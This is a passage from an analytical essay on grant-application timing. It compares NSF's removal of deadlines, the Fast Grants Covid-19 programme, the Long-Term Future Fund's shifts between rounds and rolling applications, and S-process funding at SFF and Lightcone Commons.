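The average quality of NSF's proposals could rise even if it lost some good ones. Suppose engineering had received 1,000 proposals before the change and 35% fewer afterwards, the smallest fall that Fox and colleagues report. Based on the percentages in the table, the number of underperforming proposals would fall by about 44%, from 350 to 195, and the number of exceptional ones by about 25%, from 130 to 98. Losing exceptional proposals matters little if the funder was already rejecting many of them for lack of money. If it could already fund all of them, it now has to fund weaker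 work in their place. NSF's analyses did not examine whether the research it funded got better or worse.

Programme managers also had a reason to dislike a fall in applications, because NSF had traditionally used the number of applications to argue for bigger budgets. A programme that halved its applications might appear to need less money. Carol Frost, who headed the earth sciences division, said that if the number was so easy to manipulate, "it is not a good metric".

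### The calls of August 2026

In August 2026 NSF announced 12 new calls for foundational research, worth more than $1.5 billion in total. Most of those listed in NSF's *August 2026 Notices of Funding Opportunity for Foundational Research* (2026) accept proposals at any time, but at least two do not. *Expeditions in Computing* (2026) has deadlines of 2 December for preliminary proposals and 27 July 2027 for full ones. *Emerging Frontiers in Research and Innovation* (2026), a call on wave-based computing, has deadlines of 11 February 2027 and 10 February 2028.

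NSF's *Geosciences Research* (2026) call goes furthest, with neither deadlines nor target dates. The agency expects to make 200 to 350 awards from a budget of $110 million. Since 26 September the call has replaced at least a dozen older ones, which are listed in NSF's *A new funding opportunity for core geoscience research*. Much of earth science had already lost its deadlines by 2017, so for many applicants the change is smaller than it sounds. Most of engineering and biology had lost theirs by 2018.

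Physics is more typical of the remaining fields. Under NSF's *MPS Physics Research Programs* (2026), which offers $180 million for about 300 awards, researchers may submit at any time, but each programme has a target date, and proposals that arrive after it may have to wait for the next panel. NSF's *MPS Mathematical Sciences Research Programs* (2026) gives much the same advice. Astronomy has one target date a year, which in 2026 was 16 November, and NSF's *MPS Astronomical Sciences Research Programs* (2026) warns that later proposals may not be considered until the following fiscal year. This target date works almost like a deadline, because missing it by a day could delay a proposal by many months.

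Five years after NSF removed deadlines for small computing projects, its *Future Computing Research* (2025) set two target dates a year, while still accepting proposals in between. Target dates let staff schedule panels in advance and compare proposals in batches. They also bring back much of the pressure to finish, so calls with target dates should lose fewer applicants than calls with no dates at all. NSF once treated target dates and deadlines as much the same. In 2017, its letter *Removal of Deadlines for the Following Programs* abolished "target dates" in tectonics and geophysics.

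There are no published submission figures for the new calls yet. NSF plans to study whether changes in proposal design, award length, review methods and funding speed improve the research, but it does not list submission dates among those changes. Chemistry could provide a useful test because its new call "removes all proposal submission deadlines", according to NSF, and it belongs to the same directorate as physics, mathematics and astronomy. If chemistry has no target dates either, comparing it with those fields would show how much difference a target date makes. Fesler and Fox recommend comparing programmes within a directorate because other policy changes then tend to affect both programmes.

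The new calls may not repeat the falls in submissions seen in 2015. Researchers then had to write every proposal themselves and were tempted to postpone the work. An AI agent that drafts the proposal removes much of the reason to delay. Unlike NIH, NSF sets no firm limit on how many proposals one person may submit to the geosciences or physics calls.

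## Fast Grants for Covid-19 research

After NSF removed its deadlines, researchers still usually waited months for an answer. Fast Grants, a private programme that opened on 7 April 2020, promised scientists working on Covid-19 an answer within 48 hours. Its founders were the economist Tyler Cowen, the bioengineer Patrick Hsu and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe. In their June 2021 article for a16z, *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants*, they recall finding that leading virologists were still waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing grants on the new virus.

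### How the programme decided so quickly

The founders wanted a form that scientists could finish in under 30 minutes. Proposals were at most two pages long, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health*, a memo arguing for similar government grants. Scientists could request $10,000 to $500,000, and winners usually received the money within a week of the decision.

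The programme had a short application form but restricted who could apply. Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science* required applicants to lead a research group at an academic institution and to be already working on a project that could help within six months. The founders expected a few hundred applications at most but received 4,000 in a week, nearly all of them serious. The decision rule given earlier predicts a rush like this. Half an hour of the professor's time in that example is worth $50 and a few days' wait does her little harm, so she should apply for a grant she values at $40,000 even if her chance of winning is well below 1%.

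The first round made 127 grants worth about $21 million, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*. In total, the programme received more than 6,000 applications and made more than 260 grants worth over $50 million, an average of about $190,000 each. It funded about 4% of applications, slightly below the rate expected for the ERC's latest Starting Grants. But if each application took half an hour, applicants spent only about 12 hours per grant awarded, compared with roughly 3,560 in the earlier estimate for the ERC.

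Nobody measured how long applicants spent. Piper's *Quick Grants for Scientists* (2020) reports that Silvana Konermann, the Stanford biochemist who led the reviewers, thought the form might take up to an hour. A full hour would double the figure to 23 hours. The contest model would predict much more polishing than that for a grant of up to $500,000. But applicants had a reason to hurry. UC Riverside's *Fast Grants Submissions have Reopened* (2020) warned that the second call would close as soon as enough good applications had come in.

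Konermann's team had 20 scientists, most early in their careers, who each gave perhaps 20 to 40 hours. With 6,000 applications, each got four to eight minutes of combined reading time. The founders say that at NIH, 10 to 20 scientists and officials typically review a successful application in three phases, and a decision takes 200 to 600 days. Fast Grants dropped the phases and the search for consensus. At least three reviewers read every winning application, but enthusiasm from one or two was enough for it to be funded. The team wrote its own software to assign reviews and track scores.

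The founders also reduced the supervision that normally follows a grant. Recipients could move the money to any other Covid-19 research. They had to send the programme a one-paragraph update each month for six months and post their papers as preprints.

When the programme reopened in July 2020, about three months after its launch, the founders extended the time allowed for each decision to 14 days. They said that many of the obvious projects were already under way and that closer analysis had become more useful.

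### What recipients said they gained

The founders later asked recipients how much the grant had accelerated their work. Of those who answered, 32% said by "a few months" and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. The a16z article doesn't give the number of respondents or the response rate, but there were about 260 grants, so the sample can't have been large.

Recipients were judging grants they had applied for, from a funder they might want to approach again. The founders are more cautious than their respondents. They think it quite possible that most recipients would have found the money eventually, and their best guess is that the programme sped up some important work by perhaps six months.

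An informal poll from the first round supports the more cautious view. Cowen told Inside Philanthropy that the team had asked several applicants about their funding, and that many expected money from elsewhere in four to six months. Applicants had an incentive to say that nobody else would fund them, so this answer is more believable than the 64%. It suggests that without a Fast Grant, many projects would have been delayed rather than abandoned.

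The founders surveyed only grant recipients, but a survey of rejected applicants could have settled whether the 64% figure was accurate. Fast Grants rejected more than 5,700 applications, and some must have come close to being funded. If most of those projects went ahead within a few months anyway, the grants mainly made research happen sooner, whereas if most were abandoned, the 64% would look about right.

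They also asked about science funding in general, and 57% of respondents said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications. For the professors in Myers's survey, the planned share was about 14%. The gap may exist because Fast Grants went to lab heads, many of them biomedical, who need outside money to pay their staff. People may also estimate a share of their time less carefully than they estimate hours.

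If they could spend their existing funding freely, 78% of the survey's respondents said they would change their research "a lot", 62% would work outside their usual field and 44% would pursue more hypotheses that others find unlikely. Most of them did not have that freedom, so these answers are predictions, but they suggest that the conditions attached to funding affect what scientists work on at least as much as the wait for it.

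### What a delay would have cost

The founders' best-known success is SalivaDirect, a Covid-19 test developed at Yale that uses saliva instead of a swab from deep in the nose. It needs no special collection tube and skips a processing step that required kits often in short supply. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it on 15 August 2020, a month after Yale applied. *Scalable solutions for global health* (Wyllie, Choate and colleagues, 2024) puts the materials at $1.21 to $4.39 per test and counts more than 200 laboratories and 6.5 million tests by May 2024.

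Most of those tests probably took place in the first two years, since Borfitz (2022) reported a total of seven million by August 2022. Spreading the lower figure over 24 months gives about 270,000 tests a month. At that rate, a six-month delay would have meant about 1.6 million fewer tests. It would also have moved the FDA's decision to February 2021, after most of the pandemic's first winter.

It is unclear how much of this the Fast Grant prevented. George Mason University's *Yale-sponsored COVID-19 test was partially funded by Fast Grant program* (2020) credits the programme with early support and says the test might not have been possible without it. The founders add that Yale's School of Public Health did not provide money in time. But the National Basketball Association approached the team in mid-May, about five weeks after Fast Grants opened. The league and its players' union then gave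 more than $500,000 for a study to validate the test, according to Yale Daily News (2020), and the team's paper lists several other funders. Without the Fast Grant, the test might have been delayed by one or two months, or longer if the league came forward only because early money had already produced a promising test.

A delay of a month or two would also have meant fewer lost tests than the average suggests, because the rollout began slowly. Only four laboratories offered SalivaDirect in September 2020, and Yale had approved just over 30 by the time Missakian's *As virus surges, Yale expands national rollout of SalivaDirect test* was published. SalivaDirect was also the fifth saliva test the FDA authorised, so some of these laboratories could have used another one, though perhaps at a higher price.

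Fast funding helped less when something else delayed the work. Fast Grants funded a number of drug trials in the United States, but very few took place, mostly because university ethics boards were slow to approve them. By contrast, laboratories that tracked new variants of the virus could start as soon as they were paid. The founders say their grants helped increase the amount of this work in the United States about sixfold around the beginning of 2021.

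### Criticisms and the founders' answers

According to InfluenceWatch, a partisan site that profiles donors, the Washington Post reported in October 2020 that several researchers, including infectious disease specialists, doubted that the programme's quick reviews would produce well-designed studies. Critics also thought the programme favoured prominent scientists over young ones.

The founders accept part of this. They write that they tried to find promising projects quickly "rather than to optimize for perfection or fairness", and that a 48-hour decision is not right in all circumstances. But they doubt that more time would have changed many of their decisions. They could have tested this by giving a second group of reviewers a few weeks with a sample of the same applications.

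The founders of Fast Grants had expected scientists at top universities to find money easily, and hoped to discover good work elsewhere. They were surprised that a large share of the grants went to the top twenty universities, even though the scoring took no formal account of an applicant's institution. The founders say that many of these scientists had little or no other funding at the time. The eligibility rules also favoured established scientists, because they excluded young researchers without a group of their own. Edward Mills, who received a grant for clinical trials, said in Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* that the programme had succeeded because it invested in people with a productive history.

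Fast Grants was an easy case for quick review because a university had already hired each applicant to run a laboratory, the work had already begun, and everyone agreed that the problem was urgent. Several AI safety programmes now promise similar speed, but their applicants may have no employer and no earlier research, so a reviewer can learn much less about them in eight minutes.

Speed also leaves less time to deal with conflicts of interest. The published list of recipients includes Hsu's laboratory at Berkeley, and the founders' article does not explain who decided on that application. According to *Fast Grants*, a page by The Audacious Project, one of the donors, the reviewers were anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check. The Federation of American Scientists notes that finding reviewers without conflicts is one reason NIH is slow.

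Brian Nosek, who heads the Center for Open Science, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he welcomes experiments of this kind, but that many attempts to improve science rest on good intentions "without good evidence" (*Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research*, 2023). His own centre received a Fast Grant. Defenders of slow review also have little evidence. The Federation of American Scientists cites a 2007 review that found no studies directly testing whether peer review improves the quality of funded research, and a 2018 review that reached a similar conclusion. Some later studies found a modest link between better NIH review scores and more influential research.

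### The government's own quick grants

The US government already had a quick way to fund urgent research. In 2009 NSF created two small grants, RAPID for urgent work and EAGER for early tests of unproven ideas. Congress lets NSF's own staff approve both without outside reviewers. *How the NSF Moved Faster than the NIH During COVID-19* (Institute for Progress, 2023) compares these grants with NIH's efforts.

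| Route | Who reviews | Usual time | Largest grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants | 20 outside scientists | 2 days to a decision, later 14 | $500,000 |
| NSF RAPID | NSF staff | Under a month to funding | $200,000 |
| NSF EAGER | NSF staff | Under a month to funding | $300,000 |
| NIH RADx-Tech (Covid-19 tests) | Outside panels, many members from industry | 35 days to funding | – |
| Ordinary NIH grant | Outside scientists and officials, in stages | 200–600 days to a decision | – |

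In 2020 NSF made more than 800 pandemic grants worth $140 million, almost all of them through RAPID and EAGER. It made about three times as many grants as Fast Grants did in its lifetime, at a similar average size. NSF's pandemic grantmaking peaked in May, a month after its call, while NIH's peaked in September, though NIH spent about ten times as much. Outside review can also be quick. In NIH's RADx-Tech programme it took 35 days, because experienced people from industry worked 40-hour weeks reviewing applications for little or no pay. That would be hard to repeat outside an emergency.

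The Institute for Progress argues that a funder in a crisis should worry less about weak projects, because its few biggest successes matter far more than the average grant. The institute lists the Johns Hopkins dashboard of Covid-19 cases among NSF's successes. It acknowledges that picking out successes can't show whether quick review led to funding more poor work.

In ordinary years NSF's staff make little use of these grants. When the agency launched them, its director, Arden Bement, urged programme officers to spend up to 5% of their budgets on them. *Small, Fast Grants at the National Science Foundation* (Lang, 2024) found that their combined share stayed below 3% even in 2020 and then declined. An evaluation of their predecessor, Small Grants for Exploratory Research, had also found that officers used it less than they could, even though one in ten of its grants led to transformative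 results. Lang gives no comparable figure for ordinary NSF grants, so it is hard to tell whether one in ten is high.

Lang doesn't know why officers hold back. One possible reason is that an officer who skips outside review has to answer alone for a project that fails, while a panel shares the blame. Another is that ten small grants probably take more time to arrange than one large one. Lang, who runs a charity that makes even smaller research grants, proposes hiring managers whose only job is to give out small, quick grants. These managers would have the time, and nobody could expect them to wait for a panel.

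## The Long-Term Future Fund's moves between rounds and rolling applications

Lang wanted managers whose only job was to make small, quick grants. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants for nine years, but mostly with managers who had other jobs. It was part of EA Funds, which pools donations from people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to give. By the time it closed in August 2026, the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. In its later years, most of the money went to work on risks from AI.

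The fund tried both ways of taking applications. It dropped its rounds in 2021 and brought them back in early 2025.

### From three rounds a year to applications at any time

Asya Bergal joined the fund as a manager in June 2020, when it held three rounds a year, and became its chair in February 2021. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), which she wrote as she stepped down, describes the move to rolling applications as the biggest change she pushed for. From 2021 people could apply for $1,000 to $500,000 at any time. The fund aimed to decide on most applications within 21 days and all within 42. EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project* advertises an application form that takes less than an hour.

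The table combines Bergal's figures with those in *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), the fund's report on its grants in those 11 months.

| Period | Arrangement | Applications | Grants approved | Funding rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Three rounds | 211 | 34 | 16% | $1.3M |
| March 2022 – March 2023 | Rolling | 878 | 263 | 30% | $9.1M |
| May 2023 – March 2024 | Rolling | 825 | 159 | 19% | $6.3M |

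Applications roughly quadrupled after the fund removed its deadlines, whereas NSF's fell by a third or more after it did the same. The fund's applicants had paid attention to deadlines. In 2019 one of its organisers wrote in a reminder, *Long Term Future Fund application is closing this Friday*, that 80% of applications in past rounds had arrived on the final day, but wasn't sure whether the deadline or the reminders had caused this.

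The difference may be partly because many of the fund's applicants wanted money to live on, so they had less reason than a salaried professor to put off applying. But too much else changed for the table to show the effect of rolling applications. The fund had about seven times as much to give in 2022–23 as in 2020. Around the time it dropped rounds, it began allowing private grants, with no public report. It also invited people to suggest projects. Interest in AI safety was growing among both donors and applicants. In November 2022, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX ended a large new source of money for the field, and people who had relied on that money turned to the fund.

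The funding rate seems to have tracked the total amount granted. Between the first two rows, the total granted grew sevenfold and applications fourfold while the average grant stayed between $35,000 and $38,000, so the rate rose from 16% to 30%. It then fell to 19% with no change in how people applied. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues give a higher rate of 37% for January 2022 to April 2023, perhaps because they leave out withdrawn or undecided applications.

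Bergal believes rolling applications helped the fund find projects that would otherwise have gone unfunded, because other funders either had fixed deadlines or funded a narrower range of work. With three rounds a year, someone who has an idea on a random day waits an average of two months for the next deadline, before review begins. That is a long wait for a small grant, such as the $1,500 the fund gave Joshua Clymer to rent computer chips for a first technical AI safety project. The project led to a published benchmark that tests whether models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones.

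However, Bergal is guessing, and she made the change herself. She lists seven grantees she considers great, including the prediction site Manifold Markets and the training programme SERI MATS, but doesn't say which of them the fund would have missed if it had used rounds. Zhang and colleagues also describe a biosecurity researcher who, while the fund was still considering the application, found money elsewhere to cover most of the year. The fund paid the remaining $17,000.

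### Part-time managers and hundreds of separate deadlines

The fund's managers generally worked on it three to ten hours a week, and in 2023 EA Funds had only one full-time employee. With rounds, the fund's managers could set aside a few busy weeks and then go back to their main jobs. With rolling applications, each application had its own deadline, and the managers had to work steady hours all year without a boss to answer to. Bergal says this was hard even for very conscientious people, including herself.

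The fund asked managers to work at least five hours a week, although many worked less. By a rough calculation, five managers working that minimum would have had about six hours for each application in 2020. With 878 applications, they would have had an hour and a half for each, including emails to the applicant and calls to referees.

An application then went to a fund manager for evaluation, to other managers for a vote, and on to the chair, outside advisers and finally legal review. By 2023 a single manager looked at most applications, with Bergal as the second reader, so much of the work had to wait for her. New managers needed more of her help than experienced ones, and turnover was high. She writes that the fund had gone from a lively place for debate to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

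The shortage of time also affected who got money. Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, commented on Bergal's article that managers relied on their own networks and on other people's impressions of applicants, so known applicants were much more likely to get grants and promising people outside effective altruism were easy to miss. New organisations with large budgets took longer to assess, so managers tended to fund individuals instead. If Kagan is right, accepting applications from anyone at any time helped outsiders less than it appeared to, because managers didn't have time to look into people they didn't know.

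Kagan wanted the fund to hire people with more time and less expertise. Bergal had tried managers she thought were weaker and found that they added to her work. They sometimes rejected an application she considered excellent or missed a serious drawback. She couldn't tell from their summaries when this had happened, so she read the whole application herself.

### What a median of 29 days leaves out

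From January 2022 to April 2023, the fund's median response time was 29 days. Bergal also gives a mean of 54 days over the fund's whole history, which she calls very unstable. The two figures cover somewhat different groups of applicants, but the gap between them is large enough to matter.

By then the fund's website promised an answer within eight weeks, and typically within four. It had earlier promised one within six weeks, and typically within three, as quoted in *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*. The median wait of 29 days was close to the typical four weeks. But with that median, the mean could not have been above 43 days if every applicant had heard within eight weeks. It was 54 days, so some applicants must have waited much longer than eight weeks.

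Suppose nine in ten applicants wait 30 days. For the mean to be 54 days, the tenth must wait 270. On the day they apply, all ten can expect to wait 54 days on average. After 60 days, nine have their answers and the tenth can expect to wait another seven months, with no sign that a normal wait has become a very long one.

A median response time also combines quick rejections with slower approvals. The Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund at EA Funds, had a median response time of 27 days and a mean of 42 in the months up to March 2024. For the grants it paid, the median was 57 days and the mean 61 (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, *March 2024*, 2024). Paperwork after the decision may account for part of the difference, but a successful applicant who had planned around the 27-day figure would still have waited about a month longer than expected.

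Some of the waiting came from the fund's own finances. In 2023 it was short of money and raised its bar several times, reaching a peak in about September. One manager explained that the fund was holding applications that met the old bar but not the new one, in the hope that donations would arrive. It was also trying to pass some of them to other funders. By spring 2024 the bar had dropped again, so a proposal that would have failed in September could now succeed. The fund had published a list of imaginary projects it would narrowly reject, and Zhang and colleagues told donors to read it from then on as a list of projects it would narrowly accept.

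### Certainty or speed

JJ Hepburn, who ran AI Safety Support, which helped newcomers to the field, argued that funders were trying to fix the wrong thing. Hepburn said it is worse for an applicant to get a decision in 35 days when they expected it in 30 than to get it in 85 days when they expected it in 90. Hepburn also thought that publishing average response times made matters worse. An applicant still waiting on day 35, when the median is 30, doesn't know whether to send a reminder, because it might annoy the person deciding on their income.

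We can test this with the independent researcher from the earlier example, who expects to gain $10,000 before costs and loses $4,000 a month once his two months of savings run out. The table leaves out the time between the decision and the payment.

| Wait for a decision | Cost if he applies now | Cost if he applies a month earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 54 days | $0 | $0 |
| 30 days for nine in ten, 270 days for one in ten | $2,800 | $2,400 |
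| Exactly 90 days | $4,000 | $0 |

The first two rows have the same average wait, but with the uncertain one he loses more than a quarter of what he expects to gain. So far this supports Hepburn. However, a guaranteed 90-day wait is even worse if he applies on the same day, and he loses nothing only if he can apply a month sooner. Certainty is worth more than speed to people who can plan ahead. People renewing a grant can usually do this, but not someone whose opportunity came up last week.

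Renewals were common. Logan Smith, who worked on tools for interpreting language models, received $40,000 from the fund every six months for two years. Someone on that schedule who allows two months for a decision has to apply for the next grant with only four months of results to show. Hepburn wanted funders to treat renewals differently from first grants. When a new manager who has never met a grantee turns down a renewal based on a written report, the grantee loses a job they have held for a year.

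Hepburn's ideal fund would take both applications and donations for 90 days and then close. The managers would then know exactly how much they had to give and who wanted it. They could rank the applications against each other, and would have no reason to reject a good one in case a better one came later, or to delay one in case more donations arrived. They would promise a decision date so easy to meet that they would be embarrassed to miss it. Afterwards they would publish how much people had asked for and how much the fund had given, so donors could see what had gone unfunded.

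Hepburn also thought deadlines helped applicants directly. Many people put off applying until they give up. Hepburn had probably applied more often to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had two rounds a year, than to the Long-Term Future Fund, and thought the deadline was the main reason. With rounds, a rejected applicant also knows when to try again and can compare their project with others judged under the same budget.

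Someone on the fund's side replied that a non-trivial share of its most valuable grants had needed very quick decisions. Applications also differ greatly in how long they take to assess, so a fixed decision date would delay easy cases needlessly and force the fund to reject good but difficult ones it couldn't investigate in time. Hepburn accepted that some people need money fast but wanted a separate service for them, because using one form for every kind of request makes it hard to promise applicants anything specific.

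The fund hasn't published a count of the grants that couldn't have waited for a round, so it is hard to say how much would have been lost by using rounds. Even with rolling applications, a fast decision wasn't guaranteed. By August 2023, the fund warned on its application form that it might not reply before an applicant's stated deadline, and advised people in a hurry to apply elsewhere as well. Bergal still thought they should apply to the fund, since it did answer many of them in time.

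### Applicants who stopped applying

AI Safety Support ran out of money while waiting for the fund's decision, according to Hepburn's comments under *Shutting down AI Safety Support*. Hepburn gave burnout as the other reason for closing. By then even a full grant would not have been enough, because Hepburn didn't want to be in charge when the next application was due. Hepburn mainly asked funders for better communication, which seemed much easier to achieve than faster decisions.

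After the closure, several people told Hepburn about similar experiences. Some had won grants from the fund more than once, but found the process so unpleasant that they didn't apply again and gave up their project or left the field. In terms of the decision rule, these people raised their estimate of *W*, the cost of waiting. If they have dealt with no other funder, they may use the higher estimate for other funders too. Hepburn said potential applicants and donors also heard these stories, and some then stayed away.

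People with bad experiences were the most likely to write to Hepburn then, so these accounts don't show how common the problem was. But they do describe a loss the fund would have had trouble detecting.

Other complaints were public. One applicant described a four-month wait and unanswered emails, and knew a couple of people with similar problems. An applicant to the Infrastructure Fund had expected a decision in a month and was still waiting after almost five. The fund had appeared to approve the grant after three months, then explained that it hadn't. While waiting, the applicant had paused other projects and lost money.

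EA Funds later reported figures that look much better. The median time to a decision was 20 days and the mean was 25 among applications to all its funds in the previous 90 days. In an anonymous feedback form, applicants rated the process at 4.67 out of 5 overall, the processing time at 4.58 and communication with evaluators at 4.7. They gave their lowest score, 4.3, to evaluation time.

A critic pointed out that nobody who applied in the last 90 days can have waited longer than 90 days. An application that eventually takes nine months counts as three months at most, so this method can't measure the very long waits applicants were complaining about. The critic suggested using only applications at least three months old, and publishing how long it took for 20%, 50%, 80% and 95% of applicants to hear back, along with the share still waiting. The 95% figure would partly answer Hepburn's objection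 to averages, because an applicant who had waited longer than that would know something was wrong.

The satisfaction scores have a similar weakness. EA Funds didn't say what proportion of applicants filled in the form, and applicants who had given up on getting an answer may not have filled it in. The manager who supplied the figures said that few applicants withdrew and that slow processing explained at most 5% of the withdrawals, but agreed that a few very long cases made the overall experience much worse.

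The fund was not slow by the standards of other foundations. One experienced fundraiser guessed that two months was faster than 80% of institutional funders, and that three to six months was normal. Another of the fund's defenders had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. But a charity that raises money from foundations usually has other income and someone whose job is to raise money. The Long-Term Future Fund's applicants often had neither, and the fund had promised them an answer in weeks.

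### The round of early 2025

During the arguments over delays in 2023, someone on the fund's side wrote that the fund should return to rounds if it couldn't soon hire more full-time staff, especially a chair. Linch Zhang, one of the managers, joined full time, but the fund stopped looking for an outside chair and Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, took the role. In December 2024, Zhang, Parikh and Oliver Habryka announced a trial of rounds in *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round* (2024). Applications would close on 15 February 2025 and applicants would hear back by 31 March, 44 days later. The fund would pay out most of the money by the end of April.

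Their reasons overlapped with Hepburn's. A round would give applicants a date they could rely on and show donors more clearly what their money had achieved. It would also let the managers reset their bar for funding, at a time when they saw many more good projects and less money for them.

The change lengthened the wait for some people who had applied under the old rules. The fund planned to reply to everyone in its queue before 1 February, but it would tell most of the promising applicants only that their applications had moved to the round. Someone who applied on 1 December might therefore have waited four months, until 31 March, for a decision.

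The fund kept a fast track for urgent cases and warned that the bar there would be substantially higher. This makes applicants reveal how much they need a quick answer, because they have to accept a lower chance of success to get one. In the round, the independent researcher would wait about two and a half months after the deadline for the money. If he has two months of savings, the wait costs him $2,000, so he should choose the fast track only if it gives him at least a 16% chance, compared with 20% in the round. If his savings are gone, the wait costs him $10,000, as much as he expects to gain, so even a small chance of quick money is better. The fast track deters people who would merely like to hear sooner, but it also means that the applicants who most need quick money face the higher bar.

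The application form had problems at the start. The link to it was broken on the day of the announcement, and someone looking for the fast track found it broken again on 14 February. For weeks the form also included a requirement that grants end by 31 August 2025. Parikh wrote on 11 February that this limit no longer applied to the fund, but it was still on the form three days later. Anyone planning a year's work might reasonably have decided not to apply because of it.

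The deadline was also soft. The day before it, Parikh encouraged people to send a quick application within 24 hours and said the fund would probably accept applications a few days late (*Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round (closing on Saturday)*, 2025).

Neither the fund nor its applicants seem to have said publicly whether it met its dates, so it is unclear whether the round gave people the certainty that was its main attraction. There are also no published figures for how many people applied or won grants.

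Parikh expected the next round "probably sometime next quarter". Instead, EA Funds stopped checking paperwork and paying new grants for two months that quarter, while it merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism and left its previous legal home. According to *EA Funds' Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June − 31 July*, managers could still evaluate applications, but grantees who missed the 10 June cutoff for documents had to wait until at least August for their money, however quickly the fund had approved their grants.

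No second round seems to have followed. By spring 2026 *Funding*, a directory of AI safety funders, listed the fund as taking applications on a rolling basis. The fund may still have been using rounds, since the 2025 plan also let people apply at any time and held late applications for the next batch. Manifund's table of funders lists 20 grants worth $1.2 million in 2025 under the successor fund, which didn't exist until the following year, so the Long-Term Future Fund presumably made them. If the count is right, the fund made fewer grants in 2025, the year of its round, than in 2020, though the pause and the fund's finances may explain this better than the round does.

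### Closure and a full-time successor

In August 2026 Parikh announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the fund would close. The main reasons given were that Parikh and the other managers had other work they thought more valuable, and that some of the grants Parikh was keenest on, such as those to individuals and companies or for work close to politics, created legal trouble for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Slow replies were not among the main reasons. The old managers were to keep control of about $2.8 million of the remaining money, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million went to a new fund.

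EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes a new fund that keeps rolling applications but replaces the part-time managers with a full-time team. Its grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the fund and at its launch was hiring an associate to spend more than 80% of their time on grants.

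Lundin's argument for rolling applications is close to Bergal's. Opportunities don't arise on a schedule, and applicants who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a safe job instead. Lundin also expects a good share of the best grants to go to projects the fund would never have thought to ask for.

The new arrangement needs dedicated staff to work through many small applications, but Parikh doubts that full-time grantmaking gives people the deep understanding that comes from doing research or running organisations. The old fund had relied on people who spent most of their week on such work. Bergal and Kagan had much the same disagreement about hiring, and EA Funds has now settled it in Kagan's favour.

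If the new fund answers applicants reliably while staying open all year, that would suggest the old fund's delays came from its staffing rather than from rolling applications. But this would be a fairly easy test, because the new fund started with only about $1 million and may attract fewer applications than the old one did.

At the launch, Lundin declined to promise a response time until the fund was confident of meeting it, and warned of a bumpy first few months. The fund has since set a target of six to eight weeks, at least twice the 21 days its predecessor aimed for in most cases in 2021. By November, the fund's form carried a warning about slow replies. Lundin promised a first quarterly report with figures on the fund's performance before the end of 2026. It does not seem to have come out by early December.

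## Quick grants inside slower rounds at three linked funders

Three linked funders have let applicants receive a small grant within weeks and still compete for a larger one in a slower round. The Long-Term Future Fund's fast track, by contrast, held applicants to a higher bar in return for a quick answer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has offered quick grants alongside its rounds for several years. Lightspeed Grants did so once, in 2023, and Lightcone Commons began in summer 2026. Jaan Tallinn was the main funder of SFF and Lightspeed Grants, and offered $10 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, ran Lightspeed Grants and now runs Lightcone Commons.

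### How the S-process divides the money

All three funders use the S-process, where the S stands for "simulation" because evaluators and funders can try out many ways of sharing the money before choosing one (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Each evaluator enters into the software how much good another dollar would do at each project, given what the project already has. This value usually falls as a grant grows, since the first $50,000 might pay for a researcher and the next $50,000 for a nicer office.

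Suppose Ana and Ben each have $100,000 to divide among a course, a benchmark and a podcast. Ana would fund the course until it has $80,000 and then the benchmark. Ben would fund the course only until it has $40,000 and then the podcast. In the software, they take turns giving perhaps $1,000 to the project they value most at that point. Both start with the course. After 20 turns each, it has $40,000, and Ben gives the rest of his money to the podcast. Ana keeps funding the course alone until it has $80,000, then gives her last $40,000 to the benchmark.

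| Project | Ana on her own | Ben on his own | Both giving separately | S-process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course | $80,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 | $80,000 |
| Benchmark | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Podcast | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |

If the two funders had given separately, the course would have received $120,000, more than either thought it could use well. Or each might have waited for the other to pay, leaving the course with nothing in the meantime. Lightcone Commons splits shared costs in proportion to funders' budgets when those differ. Funders can divide their money among evaluators in the same way, so a donor who trusts Ana can rank her first without reading any applications.

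Ben's podcast gets $80,000 even though Ana would have given it nothing. One enthusiastic evaluator is enough to get a project funded, as at Fast Grants. This helps unusual projects, but a project that everybody finds fairly good may get nothing because it is nobody's priority.

Evaluators can also exploit each other. If Ben knows that Ana likes the course, he can leave it off his list and give the podcast all $100,000. Ana then pays for the whole course and has only $20,000 left for the benchmark, so Ben has in effect moved $20,000 from her project to his. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has been an SFF evaluator four times, accepts that people can game the system to some extent, but says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that it is obvious when they do and that SFF shuts out those who try. On Lightcone Commons, all funders and evaluators can see each evaluator's priorities by default.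 That makes Ben's trick easier to spot, though he can still say he thinks the course is worthless.

### How one person can pay before the round

Anyone who applies to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is automatically considered for a speculation grant too. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the speculators, who can each approve these grants alone. SFF says most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. Lightspeed Grants let speculators spend their SFF budgets on its own applicants. At Lightcone Commons, funders give budgets to people they trust, who then make what the platform calls direct grants.

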